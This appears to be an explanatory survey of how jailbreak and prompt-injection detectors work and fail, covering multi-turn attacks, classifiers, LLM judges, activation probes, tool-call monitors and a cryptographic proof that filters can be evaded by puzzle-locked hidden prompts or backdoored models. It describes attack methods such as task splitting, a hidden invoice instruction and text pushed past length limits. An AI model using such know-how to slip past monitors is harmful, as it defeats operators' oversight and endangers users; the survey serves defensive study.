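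Users can also split a harmful task into innocent questions. A fraudster might ask how banks word payment warnings, how to register a web address, and how to send one message to a thousand people. Each answer is freely available and useful to honest people, but together they help someone run a phishing campaign.

Suppose the detector gives each message xᵢ a score s(xᵢ) and raises an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold t. The attack gets through if every s(xᵢ) is below t. Lowering t enough to catch the attack would also flag honest users, who send the same messages. Only the combination of messages distinguishes the fraudster, and this detector scores each message separately.

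Some systems nevertheless rely on the highest score among all the user's messages. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a detector that does this, as part of software for directing requests to different models. The reasoning is that an attacker has to send at least one message that looks adversarial. The detector should catch a single suspicious message in a long chat, but none of the fraudster's questions looks suspicious.

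Adding up the scores can fail for the same reason. Pratap and colleagues tested a standard statistical rule called CUSUM, which keeps a running total G:

Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ), with G₀ = 0

Here ℓᵢ is the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood of the message's score in an attack to its likelihood in a harmless conversation. The detector stops the chat when G reaches a limit. This rule is proven to detect attacks with near-optimal speed, provided that ℓ is positive on average once an attack has begun. If four messages contribute −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.3, G goes 0, 0, 0.1, 0 and never builds up. In the experiments, the detector stopped only 12% of the conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded.

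### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Several groups in 2026 built detectors that combine information across turns. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) at the security company Zscaler, reports the most detailed results. Their main engineering problem was the amount of computation. The type of network they used compares every token with every other, so a conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each requires about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Encoding each turn separately requires about 1.6 million.

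Their detector therefore works in two stages. A language model with 278 million parameters turns each message or reply into a short numerical summary. A smaller network then compares the summaries, using their order and who wrote each turn, and can also use individual words from the conversation. It was trained on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks.

On a test set of 14,038 conversations, the detector identified 92.1% of jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 2.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, acting as an LLM judge, identified 78.3% with a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Replacing the detector's second network with a plain average of the summaries lowered its detection rate to 75.6%. Both versions encoded the individual turns with the same kind of model, so the drop is good evidence that the relations between turns carried useful information.

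The reported figures are less certain outside this test because the company assembled the test set itself and many of the attacks are synthetic. The harmless chats used in training and testing also came largely from the same public collections, although the researchers removed duplicates. The detector reads only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, so an attacker could hide text in a long turn or push early messages out of view.

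*DeepContext* (Albrethsen and Kumar, 2026) uses a recurrent network, which updates a stored state after each turn instead of rereading the conversation. Albrethsen and Kumar report an F1 score of 0.84, against 0.67 for Meta's Prompt Guard 2. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect score is 1. The detector takes less than 20 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor. Both authors work for a vendor, Highflame.

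*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests the value of history more directly by comparing the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. Adding them raised accuracy from 77% to 89% and cut the false-positive rate from 51% to 22%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, which would mean that false alarms fell from 42 to 18. The improvement is large, but the test was small, and an operator still couldn't use a detector that blocks about one in five harmless conversations.

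*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes combining three signals across a whole session: how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose, how much related information the user has collected, and whether the model is becoming more compliant. It treats a change of topic as too weak a signal to trigger an intervention by itself, because harmless conversations also change topic, such as when a traveller asks first about flights and later about visa rules.

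### When more history makes detection worse

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found that a detector can do worse when given more of the conversation. They adapted GradSafe, which scores single prompts. GradSafe adds an agreeing word such as "Sure" after the user's text and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. A prompt gets a high score if its gradient is similar to those of known unsafe prompts. The researchers scored groups of one or more consecutive user messages and kept the highest score.

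The test used 537 attacks written by people and 149 successful Crescendo attacks. For harmless text, it compared synthetic chats with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of chat logs. The table gives the AUC.

| Attacks | Harmless chats | Model | One message at a time | Three at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Synthetic | Llama 3.1 8B | Not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
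| Written by people | Real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo | Real | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Written by people | Real | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked almost perfect against synthetic chats because these were short, polite and about subjects such as cooking. A threshold that flagged 9% of the synthetic chats flagged 91% of the real ones from WildChat. Some WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, so a few of those flags may have been correct, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

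When the detector scored several messages together, successful Crescendo attacks tended to score lower than harmless chats. Sheta and colleagues suggest that Crescendo messages are calm and formal, while real users can be emotional or ask about sensitive subjects. They also think that harmless messages dilute the signal. That explanation doesn't hold for Qwen, where using all the messages gave the best result, though still a poor one.

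These results contradict Hu and colleagues less than they seem to. GradSafe derives its measure of danger from single prompts, and in this test it received none of the model's replies, where Crescendo's harmful content appears. The Zscaler detector was trained on whole conversations and receives every reply except the last. More history seems to help a detector that has learned how turns relate to each other, and to hurt one that simply receives a longer text. Google's work on probes also leaves many-turn attacks partly unsolved, so operators shouldn't assume that a detector validated on single messages will work on a whole conversation joined into one text.

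Even a detector that recognises the whole attack may raise the alarm at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the interval between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. With false positives limited to 10%, the judge with the best timing flagged 93% of split-up attacks, but its first alarm fell within that interval in at most 50% of all attacks. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early alarm still stops a real attack, but at that point the operator has little evidence that the user intends harm.

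### Where two taxonomies disagree

Researchers need categories to report which attacks a detector misses, but they divide the attacks differently, so the same attack can end up under quite different headings. Giarrusso and colleagues name seven families, based on how the text gets the model to comply. Hu and colleagues sort the jailbreaks in their training data into eight strategies, based mostly on how the conversation develops.

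| Attack | Giarrusso and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a harmful task into innocent questions | Cognitive overload | Task decomposition |
| Moving slowly from a harmless topic to a forbidden one | Data poisoning | Gradual escalation |
| Pressing the same request after a refusal | Persuasion | Refusal persistence |
| Telling the model to ignore earlier instructions | Goal conflict | Prompt injection and other strategies |
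| Writing the request in code | Encoding and obfuscation | No category of its own |

The disagreement over splitting a task matters because the name can affect what a developer looks for. A developer who thinks of it as "cognitive overload", in which the model loses track of a complicated request, might look for complexity and miss the fraudster's simple questions. The term "task decomposition" gives the developer a reason to consider those questions together. The label "data poisoning" is also awkward, because security specialists normally use it for tampering with training data.

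The two groups also count differently. Giarrusso and colleagues allow several labels per conversation, so their seven families add up to 2,296 labels for 1,364 conversations. Hu and colleagues put each jailbreak in exactly one category, and half of them fall under "framing and disguise". In their training data, a conversation also counts as a jailbreak only if the model produced harmful content. The attempt failed in 1,179 of the Rome conversations, and under that rule a failed attempt at harmful content would count as safe. A detector trained on one set of labels could therefore score lower on the other even when it correctly applies what it learned.

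A taxonomy can also help a detector directly. Giarrusso and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge 91 conversations containing successful jailbreaks. It flagged 66% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy in its prompt and 78% with it. The test contained no harmless conversations, so the longer prompt may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. When the researchers asked it to name the techniques, it identified on average only 26% of the correct families, even with the taxonomy in its prompt.

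Both taxonomies mainly describe what a user can type. Giarrusso and colleagues include instructions hidden in uploaded files, but neither taxonomy has categories for poisoned tool descriptions, stored memory or messages between agents. A team using either one as a checklist for an agent would miss much of what strangers can send it.

### What each kind of application has to cover

An application's exposure depends on who can write to it and what it can do. The table assumes a public chatbot with no tools, an assistant that searches and summarises a company's files for its staff, an agent that uses websites through the user's account, and a coding agent that reads a repository and runs commands. Adding a feature can move an application into another row. A chatbot that gains web search, for example, needs the protection listed for web pages.

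| Application | Attacks by the user | Attacks through content | Attacks on the detector | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Every family, including many-turn attacks and system prompt extraction | Text that a user copies from elsewhere, and images if the chatbot accepts them | Repeated rewording after a block, requests that make a guard model answer | Fiction, medical and security questions, rare languages |
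| Document assistant | Mainly extraction and professional framing, since the company knows its users | Documents, emails, scanned images and stored memory, often to produce a false summary or leak data | Phrases that make the assistant skip a file, instructions beyond the detector's length limit | Contracts, manuals and forms full of instructions |
| Browsing agent | Harmful tasks split into ordinary steps | Web pages, tool results, images, stored memory and messages from other agents | Phrases on a page that stop the agent from reading it | Buttons, advertisements, articles about prompt injection |
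| Coding agent | Requests for malicious code, split into parts or framed as security testing | Repository files, bug reports, package documentation, tool descriptions, command output and messages from other agents | Code comments that set off an alarm and halt a review, very long files | Security tests, encoded data, log files, installation steps |

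## How detectors work

To compute the score s(x), some detectors only measure how unusual the wording is, others run a second language model, and others check what the application is about to do. The design determines how long the user waits, how much the operator pays, and which attacks leave the score unchanged. The invoice with a hidden instruction for a finance assistant to forward mail about payments is a useful test case for each design.

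### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a reference model over the text once and measures how badly the model predicts it. The reference model can be small. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For a text x of n tokens, the filter computes

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the reference model gave to the token that actually came next.

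Averaging perplexity over the whole text can hide a short attack. Suppose a 200-token email has a perplexity of 20, and an attacker adds 20 machine-optimised tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the complete email is only about 33. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) therefore also tests a filter that scores the text in chunks of 10 tokens and raises an alarm if any chunk is too improbable. This filter would detect the string added to the email.

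Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity they found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that the filter would flag prompts for odd text rather than for their subject. On ordinary instructions, the filter still raised a false alarm about 6% of the time when it scored the whole text and about 9% when it scored the text in chunks. The researchers consider these rates too high for rejecting prompts outright and suggest passing suspicious ones to other defences.

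Alon and Kamfonas found that some harmless prompts had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. These harmless prompts were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, formulas, misspellings or languages other than English. Machine-optimised strings make a prompt longer, so they trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test, it caught all but four of 359 machine-generated attacks but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

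Fluent attacks pass a perplexity filter because perplexity depends on how predictable the words are, and a request to forward some emails is very predictable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, reports the same pattern for retrieved emails, where the filter worked extremely well against an automated attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text. *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, by Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, reports that the perplexities of attacks and harmless prompts were almost inseparable in the collection it examined. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because it flags harmless prompts along with the attacks.

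### Fine-tuned text classifiers

To build a fine-tuned text classifier, a developer takes a network already trained on general text and trains it further on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. The classifier splits the input into tokens, computes a vector that represents the whole text, and converts that vector into a score for each label. It generates no text, so one pass through a fairly small network is enough.

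The training labels determine what a classifier looks for. Meta's first Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had separate labels for jailbreaks and indirect injections. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Prompt Guard 2, which has the narrower task of detecting explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its rules or imitating the format of its internal prompts. It checks both user messages and tool results for these techniques, which are repetitive and therefore easier for a small classifier to learn. But the invoice's hidden line may only ask for some emails to go to another address, which is outside the narrower task.

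According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's documentation for the smaller of two models, the training data include synthetic injections and material from attacks that Meta staged against earlier versions. Meta also added a training penalty that discourages the classifier from fitting the harmless examples too closely, and changed how the software splits text into tokens, because attackers insert spaces to break up familiar phrases. Meta measured the 86-million-parameter model at 92 milliseconds to score 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the 22-million-parameter model at 19 milliseconds.

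Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier can read at most 512 tokens at once, which is a few hundred English words. Meta's page for the model recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 10,000-token contract needs 20 segments. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless contract has an 18% chance of at least one. If an instruction is split between two segments, neither may contain enough of it to be recognised. Overlapping the segments helps, but it requires more scans and creates more chances of a false alarm.

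Some larger classifiers accept much longer inputs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on Openness in Artificial Intelligence and AI Safety, lists WildGuard with 7 billion parameters and a limit of 32,000 tokens. WildGuard writes its verdict as text, so it works much like a specially trained LLM judge.

Protect AI's widely used detector is closer to Prompt Guard. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes it as a version of DeBERTa, the same family of networks, fine-tuned on collections of prompt injections. In Fomin's tests it flagged none of the plainly harmful requests. A request for dangerous information needn't contain an injection, so a detector trained to find injections can be a poor filter for dangerous content. An operator who expects one classifier to catch both may leave a whole category of attack unchecked.

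A classifier can be even smaller. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, of the security company TrendAI, weighted each word or word fragment by how often it appears in the prompt and how rare it is elsewhere. They compressed these weights into three numbers per prompt and trained a simple classifier on features derived from them. The company reports an F1 score of about 0.96 and presents the method as suitable for its own security platform. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks in their single dataset may have lacked variety, which would make them easy to tell apart from harmless prompts.

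### Why a text-only classifier may not represent an agent's tools

An agent's model receives a schema for each tool, a structured definition that gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. The schema for an email tool might require a recipient, a subject and a body. The model also receives a record of which tools it has called and what they returned.

Fomin points out that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, a larger Meta classifier, can't represent schemas in their input. They also can't represent conversations in which the roles do not alternate, as when an agent makes several tool calls between two user messages.

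Suppose one assistant can only summarise invoices and another can also send mail. Both receive the invoice with the hidden line, but only the second can forward anything. A text-only classifier receives the same string x from both and must return the same score s(x), so no threshold can separate the two cases.

A developer could put the schemas before the invoice as ordinary text. But the classifier may never have seen that format in training, and the definitions of a few dozen tools alone could fill a 512-token window. A classifier trained on complete agent transcripts might be able to use them. Access to the schemas isn't enough, though. An LLM judge that Fomin tested on attacks against agents detected only about a fifth of them. Activation probes, the method he favours, did much better in his tests. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security for agents.

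### LLM judges

To use an LLM judge, the operator writes a prompt that defines an attack, inserts the text to be checked, and asks for a verdict. A program then extracts the verdict from the answer. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt, without training anything, and the judge can process a long conversation or generate an explanation of why it raised an alarm. However, each check requires another run of a language model. Wu and Maslowski (2025) say in *CourtGuard* that this can take several seconds on a local computer.

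Small changes to a judge's prompt can change its results a great deal. When Fomin gave the same judge four different prompts, its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the operator has to choose among prompts, each with a fixed balance between missed attacks and false positives.

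Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, get a continuous score by reading the numbers from which the judge would choose its next word. They ask for a grade from 0 to 9 and don't wait for the judge to write one. The software takes the probability p(v) that the judge gives to each digit v, rescaled so that the ten add up to 1, and computes the average grade:

s₊ = Σ v · p(v), for v = 0, …, 9

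If the judge gives 60% to the digit 8, 30% to 7 and 10% to 2, then s₊ is 7.1. A second prompt asks how harmless the text is, which yields another average, s₋. The final score is

s = ½ s₊ + ½ (9 − s₋)

With s₋ at 2.5, the final score would be 6.8. The operator can now set a threshold anywhere between 0 and 9. Asking in both directions should cancel some of the judge's tendency to grade high or low regardless of the text. The method needs access to the digit probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and the average is limited by how well the judge understands the text.

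Other designs divide the judgement among several models. In CourtGuard, one model argues that the text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and gives the verdict. Because the first two run at the same time, the delay is roughly that of two model runs, but the operator pays for three. Wu and Maslowski found that CourtGuard produced fewer false alarms than a single judge but was generally worse at catching attacks. The argument that a text is harmless can prevent an innocent email from being flagged, but it can also lead the third model to let an attack through.

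All these judges read text that the attacker wrote, and they may follow an instruction in it. They also need information about what the application is supposed to do. If the operator gives the judge the invoice without the clerk's request, the judge can't determine whether the clerk asked for the forwarding.

### Activation probes

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers, called its activation. A probe takes one of these vectors and computes a score from it:

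s(x) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, and the developer learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Fomin takes h from the last token of the user's message, because the model has processed all the preceding text by that point. For Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs 4,096 weights and one constant.

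When the probe uses activations from the model it protects, that model has already computed h, so the probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, far fewer than running a second model would. However, many operators use a model through its developer's service and don't receive its activations. They could run a smaller open model alongside it and probe that, as Fomin suggests, but this adds the computation of a second model, and an attack may affect the two models differently. A new version of the protected model also changes the activations, so the developer has to train the probe again.

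The developer must choose the layer and token as well. On one collection of email injections, Fomin's probe caught 71% when it read the last token of the user's message and 29% when it read a token slightly later. On a different set of attacks, the later token worked better. The weights w mark the direction that best separated the training examples. That direction may reflect the attack itself or only the style of the collection the examples came from.

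Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that a probe on one layer misses what happens in the others. Their detector compares the new prompt with a stored set of examples, records how its nearest harmless neighbours rank at every layer, and looks for an unusual sequence across the layers. They expect a jailbreak to start out near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. The detector learns what is normal from harmless prompts alone, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks, but it needs activations from many layers.

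TaskTracker measures a change in activation, which suits indirect injection. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues introduced it in *Get my drift?*. The software records the activation after the model has read the user's request, then again after the model has also read the external text. A classifier scores the difference:

Δ = h_after − h_before, s = σ(w · Δ + b)

Subtracting the first vector removes much of the effect of the user's own request. An ordinary invoice adds facts about a payment, so it should change the activation differently from an invoice that contains a new instruction. The model has to process the request both with and without the invoice, though it can reuse some of the computation.

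A document that gives a false bank account but no instruction may produce an ordinary difference. Another problem arises when the user asks the assistant to follow instructions in the document, such as the steps in a colleague's email. The task then changes as it would in an attack, but with the user's permission.

### Tests with a hidden answer and repeated runs

A detector can also give a model a small task and check whether external text, such as an invoice, disrupts it. The software generates a random code and asks a test model to repeat it while ignoring the invoice text that follows. If the answer contains the code, the invoice passes. If it doesn't, the invoice probably contained an instruction that the model followed instead, and the software raises an alarm. The attacker can't supply the right answer in advance because the code is new each time.

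This test works best with a model that is easily diverted by injected instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore fine-tunes the test model to be more vulnerable to them. The training alternates between searching for injections that would go undetected and adjusting the model so that it fails to repeat the code when it reads them. Checking each external text requires one short model run. The test misses false information that contains no instruction, and any injection that steers the main model without stopping the test model from repeating the code.

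*MELON*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), runs the agent a second time without the user's request. Suppose a clerk asks which invoices are due this week, and the agent reads the inbox and then proposes to forward the payment emails. MELON reruns the agent with the same inbox but replaces the clerk's question with a neutral one. If the agent again proposes to forward the emails, the inbox must have prompted it rather than the clerk's question. MELON compares the tool calls from the two runs and raises an alarm when they are similar enough.

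Suppose instead that the clerk asks the assistant to send a supplier a reminder. The normal run proposes an email, the other run doesn't, and the email can go out. This comparison tests what caused an action more directly than a search for suspicious words does, but it roughly doubles the number of model runs. It can't catch a false summary, which needs no tool call, and it may raise a false alarm when the user asks the assistant to carry out the instructions in a document. It could also miss an attack that takes effect only when the user's real request is present, because the other run would then have no tool call to compare.

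Some older defences repeat the work on altered copies of the user's prompt, and Pratap and colleagues describe several:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies in their setup, changes a tenth of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the resulting answers show a successful jailbreak. The operator pays for ten answers.
- Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a filter on each shortened version. Allowing for up to 20 deletions takes 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker added a disguise of at most that length, one version will contain only the original harmful request.
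- Semantic Smoothing makes several copies by paraphrasing, summarising or translating the prompt, and also takes a vote.

These methods rely on edits to the prompt breaking the attack more easily than the request. Such edits usually break machine-optimised strings, but a role-play scenario still means the same thing after a few spelling mistakes or a paraphrase, and it has no separate ending to delete.

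### Monitors of outputs and tool calls

Detectors that read the input have to predict how the model will react, while an output monitor can examine what the model produced, using any of the text classifiers or judges already described. A tool-call monitor receives the tool's name and exact arguments, such as the recipient of an email, so it can check whether the email would leave the company instead of predicting this from, say, the text of an invoice in the model's input.

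Chennabasappa and colleagues include two such monitors in LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source set of detectors. AlignmentCheck is an LLM judge that reads an agent's written reasoning and looks for signs that its goal has moved away from the user's. CodeShield applies fixed rules to code the model writes in any of eight programming languages. In one of their examples, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a popular web page. The page contains no injection, so Prompt Guard 2 has nothing to detect, but CodeShield rejects the code because it matches a pattern known to be dangerous.

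Rules such as CodeShield's take little compute and give consistent results, but they cover only dangers that someone has described in advance. AlignmentCheck can assess new kinds of diversion, but it requires a larger model, and Meta calls it experimental. It also depends on the agent's written reasoning, which may omit the influence of a poisoned page. Any output monitor would need a reliable record of the supplier's account to catch a false invoice summary.

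### When the detector runs

The operator can run detectors before, during or after generation, the stage at which the model writes its answer or proposes an action.

| Placement | What the detector can read | What an alarm can still prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | User messages, retrieved text, tool descriptions, activations from reading them | The model acting on the text at all | The detector has to judge an attack that may not work |
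| During generation | The answer so far and the model's current activations | The rest of the answer | The user may already have read the harmful part |
| After generation | The complete answer or proposed tool call | Delivery of the answer or execution of the call | The user waits for both the answer and the check |

Checking the input doesn't always delay the user. Wu and Maslowski note that CourtGuard can run in parallel with an application that doesn't alter a database or anything else. If the check takes 0.5 seconds and the answer takes 2, the user waits 2 seconds instead of 2.5. The application has to hold back the answer until the check is complete, and it wastes the computation if it discards the answer. An agent that might send mail has to wait for the check to finish before it acts.

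Monitoring during generation matters most for long answers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, can stop an answer partway through. An operator can release text in batches after checking each one, but a short batch may not contain enough of the answer to judge, and a long one makes the user wait.

An agent goes through these stages many times in one task, because the result of each tool call becomes part of the next input. Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent that reads a poisoned review site. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first and, if it detects the injection, the application drops the page. If the page gets through and the agent starts to summarise the user's private chat history, AlignmentCheck should flag this as unrelated to planning a holiday. The application can then stop the agent before it sends the summary to the attacker. The example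 doesn't measure how often Meta's design works.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Operators can reduce the cost of a good detector by using it only where a cheaper one has found something suspicious. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per message and the expensive one 100. If the cheap check flags 5% of messages and passes only those on, the average cost is

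1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units

Running the expensive check on every message would cost 100. The time saved can be similar, although the 5% of users whose messages need both checks wait the longest.

The cascade raises an alarm only when both checks flag the message. If each catches 95% of attacks and their errors are independent, the two together catch

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%

In a two-stage cascade, a check that needs more compute examines only the messages flagged by a first, lighter check, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch attacks the first one missed. The two checks' errors may well not be independent. If each check alone catches 95% of attacks, the cascade catches 95% if both miss exactly the same attacks and 90% if they never miss the same one. If the first check wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the second confirms 2% of those, only 0.1% of harmless messages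 end in an alarm.

An operator can recover most of the lost detection by making the first stage more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold lets the first stage catch 99% of attacks but makes it flag 20% of all messages. The average compute per message rises to 21 units, still about a fifth of the original, and the two stages together catch about 94% of attacks if their errors are independent.

The second stage can catch only the attacks that the first stage flags. If the first stage were a perplexity filter, the hidden line in the invoice would never reach the judge. An attacker can also drive up the system's resource use by sending harmless messages that trigger the first check. If half of all messages went on to the second stage, the system would use an average of 51 units per message.

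Detectors can also be combined in the opposite way, so that an alarm from either one is enough to block a message. If two detectors each catch 95% of attacks independently, together they catch 99.75%. But the detector that uses more compute must then check every message the other hasn't already blocked, and the false alarms of both add up. Applications often mix the two arrangements, using a cascade on incoming text and a separate monitor on tool calls.

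### What the large cloud providers sell

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell detectors as services that an application calls over the internet. The descriptions here follow the companies' documentation as of 2025, including their claims about what each product covers.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields accepts the user's message and any documents in separate fields, and reports whether it detected an attack in each. In the finance example, the application would submit the clerk's question as the message and the invoice as a document. Prompt Shields could then flag the invoice without flagging the clerk's question. Microsoft says the check on user messages covers attempts to change the system's rules, role-play, encoded text and invented conversations inside the prompt, and the check on documents covers hidden instructions from third parties.

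Google's Model Armor screens both prompts and responses. An administrator creates a template that turns on individual filters, including one for prompt injection and jailbreaks and others for sensitive data, dangerous links and harmful content. The administrator also chooses the minimum confidence level at which the injection filter reports a match. Choosing from a few fixed levels is simpler than setting a numerical threshold but prevents fine adjustment. Google says the service can also protect other companies' models.

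Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has filters for harmful content, personal data and what Amazon calls prompt attacks. The prompt-attack filter has an adjustable strength and checks only inputs. Developers have to mark which part of the input came from the user, because the operator's system prompt contains instructions that could otherwise set off the filter. Amazon warns that, with some ways of calling a model, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks at all if these marks are missing, even when it is switched on.

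## What proofs and error arithmetic show about detection

Researchers can establish some limits on detectors without testing any. A proof applies to every detector that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has built yet, but its practical value depends on how well those assumptions fit real products. Arithmetic shows how an error rate that looks small in a test can produce many errors in an application that handles a million requests, or make at least one error likely when an agent reads 200 passages in one task.

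### Hiding a prompt in a time-lock puzzle

The main proof about filters is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, where Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, for some powerful models, no fast filter placed in front of the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They assume that the filter's developer can send test prompts to the model during training, but that the filter has no access to the model's weights when it runs. The filter must also let ordinary prompts through, so it can't simply block everything.

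The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. In a version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the creator multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and publishes n, a random number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver starts with r, squares it, takes the remainder, and repeats this t times. Cryptographers believe that there is no substantial shortcut for someone who doesn't know p and q. Extra processors don't help either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The creator, who knows both primes, can replace the enormous exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

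For example, let p = 11 and q = 23, so that n = 253, and let r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. The solver has to square a million times. The creator calculates that 2^1,000,000 mod (10 × 22) is 56, and then that 2^56 mod 253 is 163. This takes a few dozen multiplications. Anyone can factor 253, so real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.

In Ball and colleagues' proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then processes the puzzle so that it and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits, R, and disguises R as ordinary text. A language model picks each word partly by chance, so when two words are equally likely, a program can use the next bit of R to choose between them. The resulting text is as natural as anything else the model writes, and anyone with the same model can recover the bits from the words.

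The model under attack has to be one that does the following with every prompt:

1. It recovers R from the wording.
2. It solves the puzzle by squaring t times.
3. It decrypts the hidden request with the solution.
4. It follows the request if it appears on a stored list of harmful prompts, and otherwise answers the visible prompt as usual.

The filter can't run long enough to complete the second step. If it flagged 1% of harmless prompts and 30% of the disguised ones, someone could use it to distinguish time-lock puzzles from random bits in far fewer than t steps, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. The filter's detection rate on disguised prompts can therefore be only slightly higher than its false-positive rate at any threshold, and its AUC on them is close to 0.5.

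### How well the assumptions fit real filters

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behavior is contrived. An ordinary chat model doesn't search the wording of a friendly question for hidden bits, so these prompts would have no effect on it. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model, including a malicious one. They also point to the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which thieves stole over $60 million through a weakness that had once seemed artificial. These are good reasons to take the theorem seriously, but they don't show that filters must fail on the models operators use now.

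The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong. The article does describe a practical attack inspired by the proof, in which researchers got enciphered requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

The formal theorem also requires a larger difference in speed than it first appears to. It covers filters that run in far fewer than t^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, it would cover filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. Ball and colleagues compare this with current practice, where Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, might protect much larger models. But a guard model 50 times smaller than the main model is faster only by a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't prove that the puzzle would defeat it, though it may well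 do so.

Two variants also defeat filters that are slower than the model. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses a public key, and the matching private key is built into the model. Both rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem, but they require a model built to work with attackers, which amounts to a backdoor.

The theorem's assumption about access fits real systems better. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes that most production systems use separate guard models, which don't receive the main model's internal activations. Activation probes do receive them, so the theorem doesn't apply to probes, but that isn't evidence that probes work. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper containing the theorem, concludes that filtering requires access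 to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model itself uses. That follows if a filter has to be secure for every possible model. An operator who wants to stop most attacks on one particular model may need much less.

### Filters that read the answer or rewrite the prompt

Ball and colleagues also prove that a model can be altered to give harmful answers that no practical output filter can detect, even though the filter can use more computation than the model. The proof assumes a measure of harm that represents what happens when someone acts on an answer, and that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The altered model gives ordinary-looking answers that contain hidden harmful messages, each locked in a puzzle that would take any practical filter far too long to solve. The measure of harm counts the hidden message, so the answer is harmful even though the filter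 can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't cover a plainly written weapon recipe or an email to a forbidden address. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain clients.

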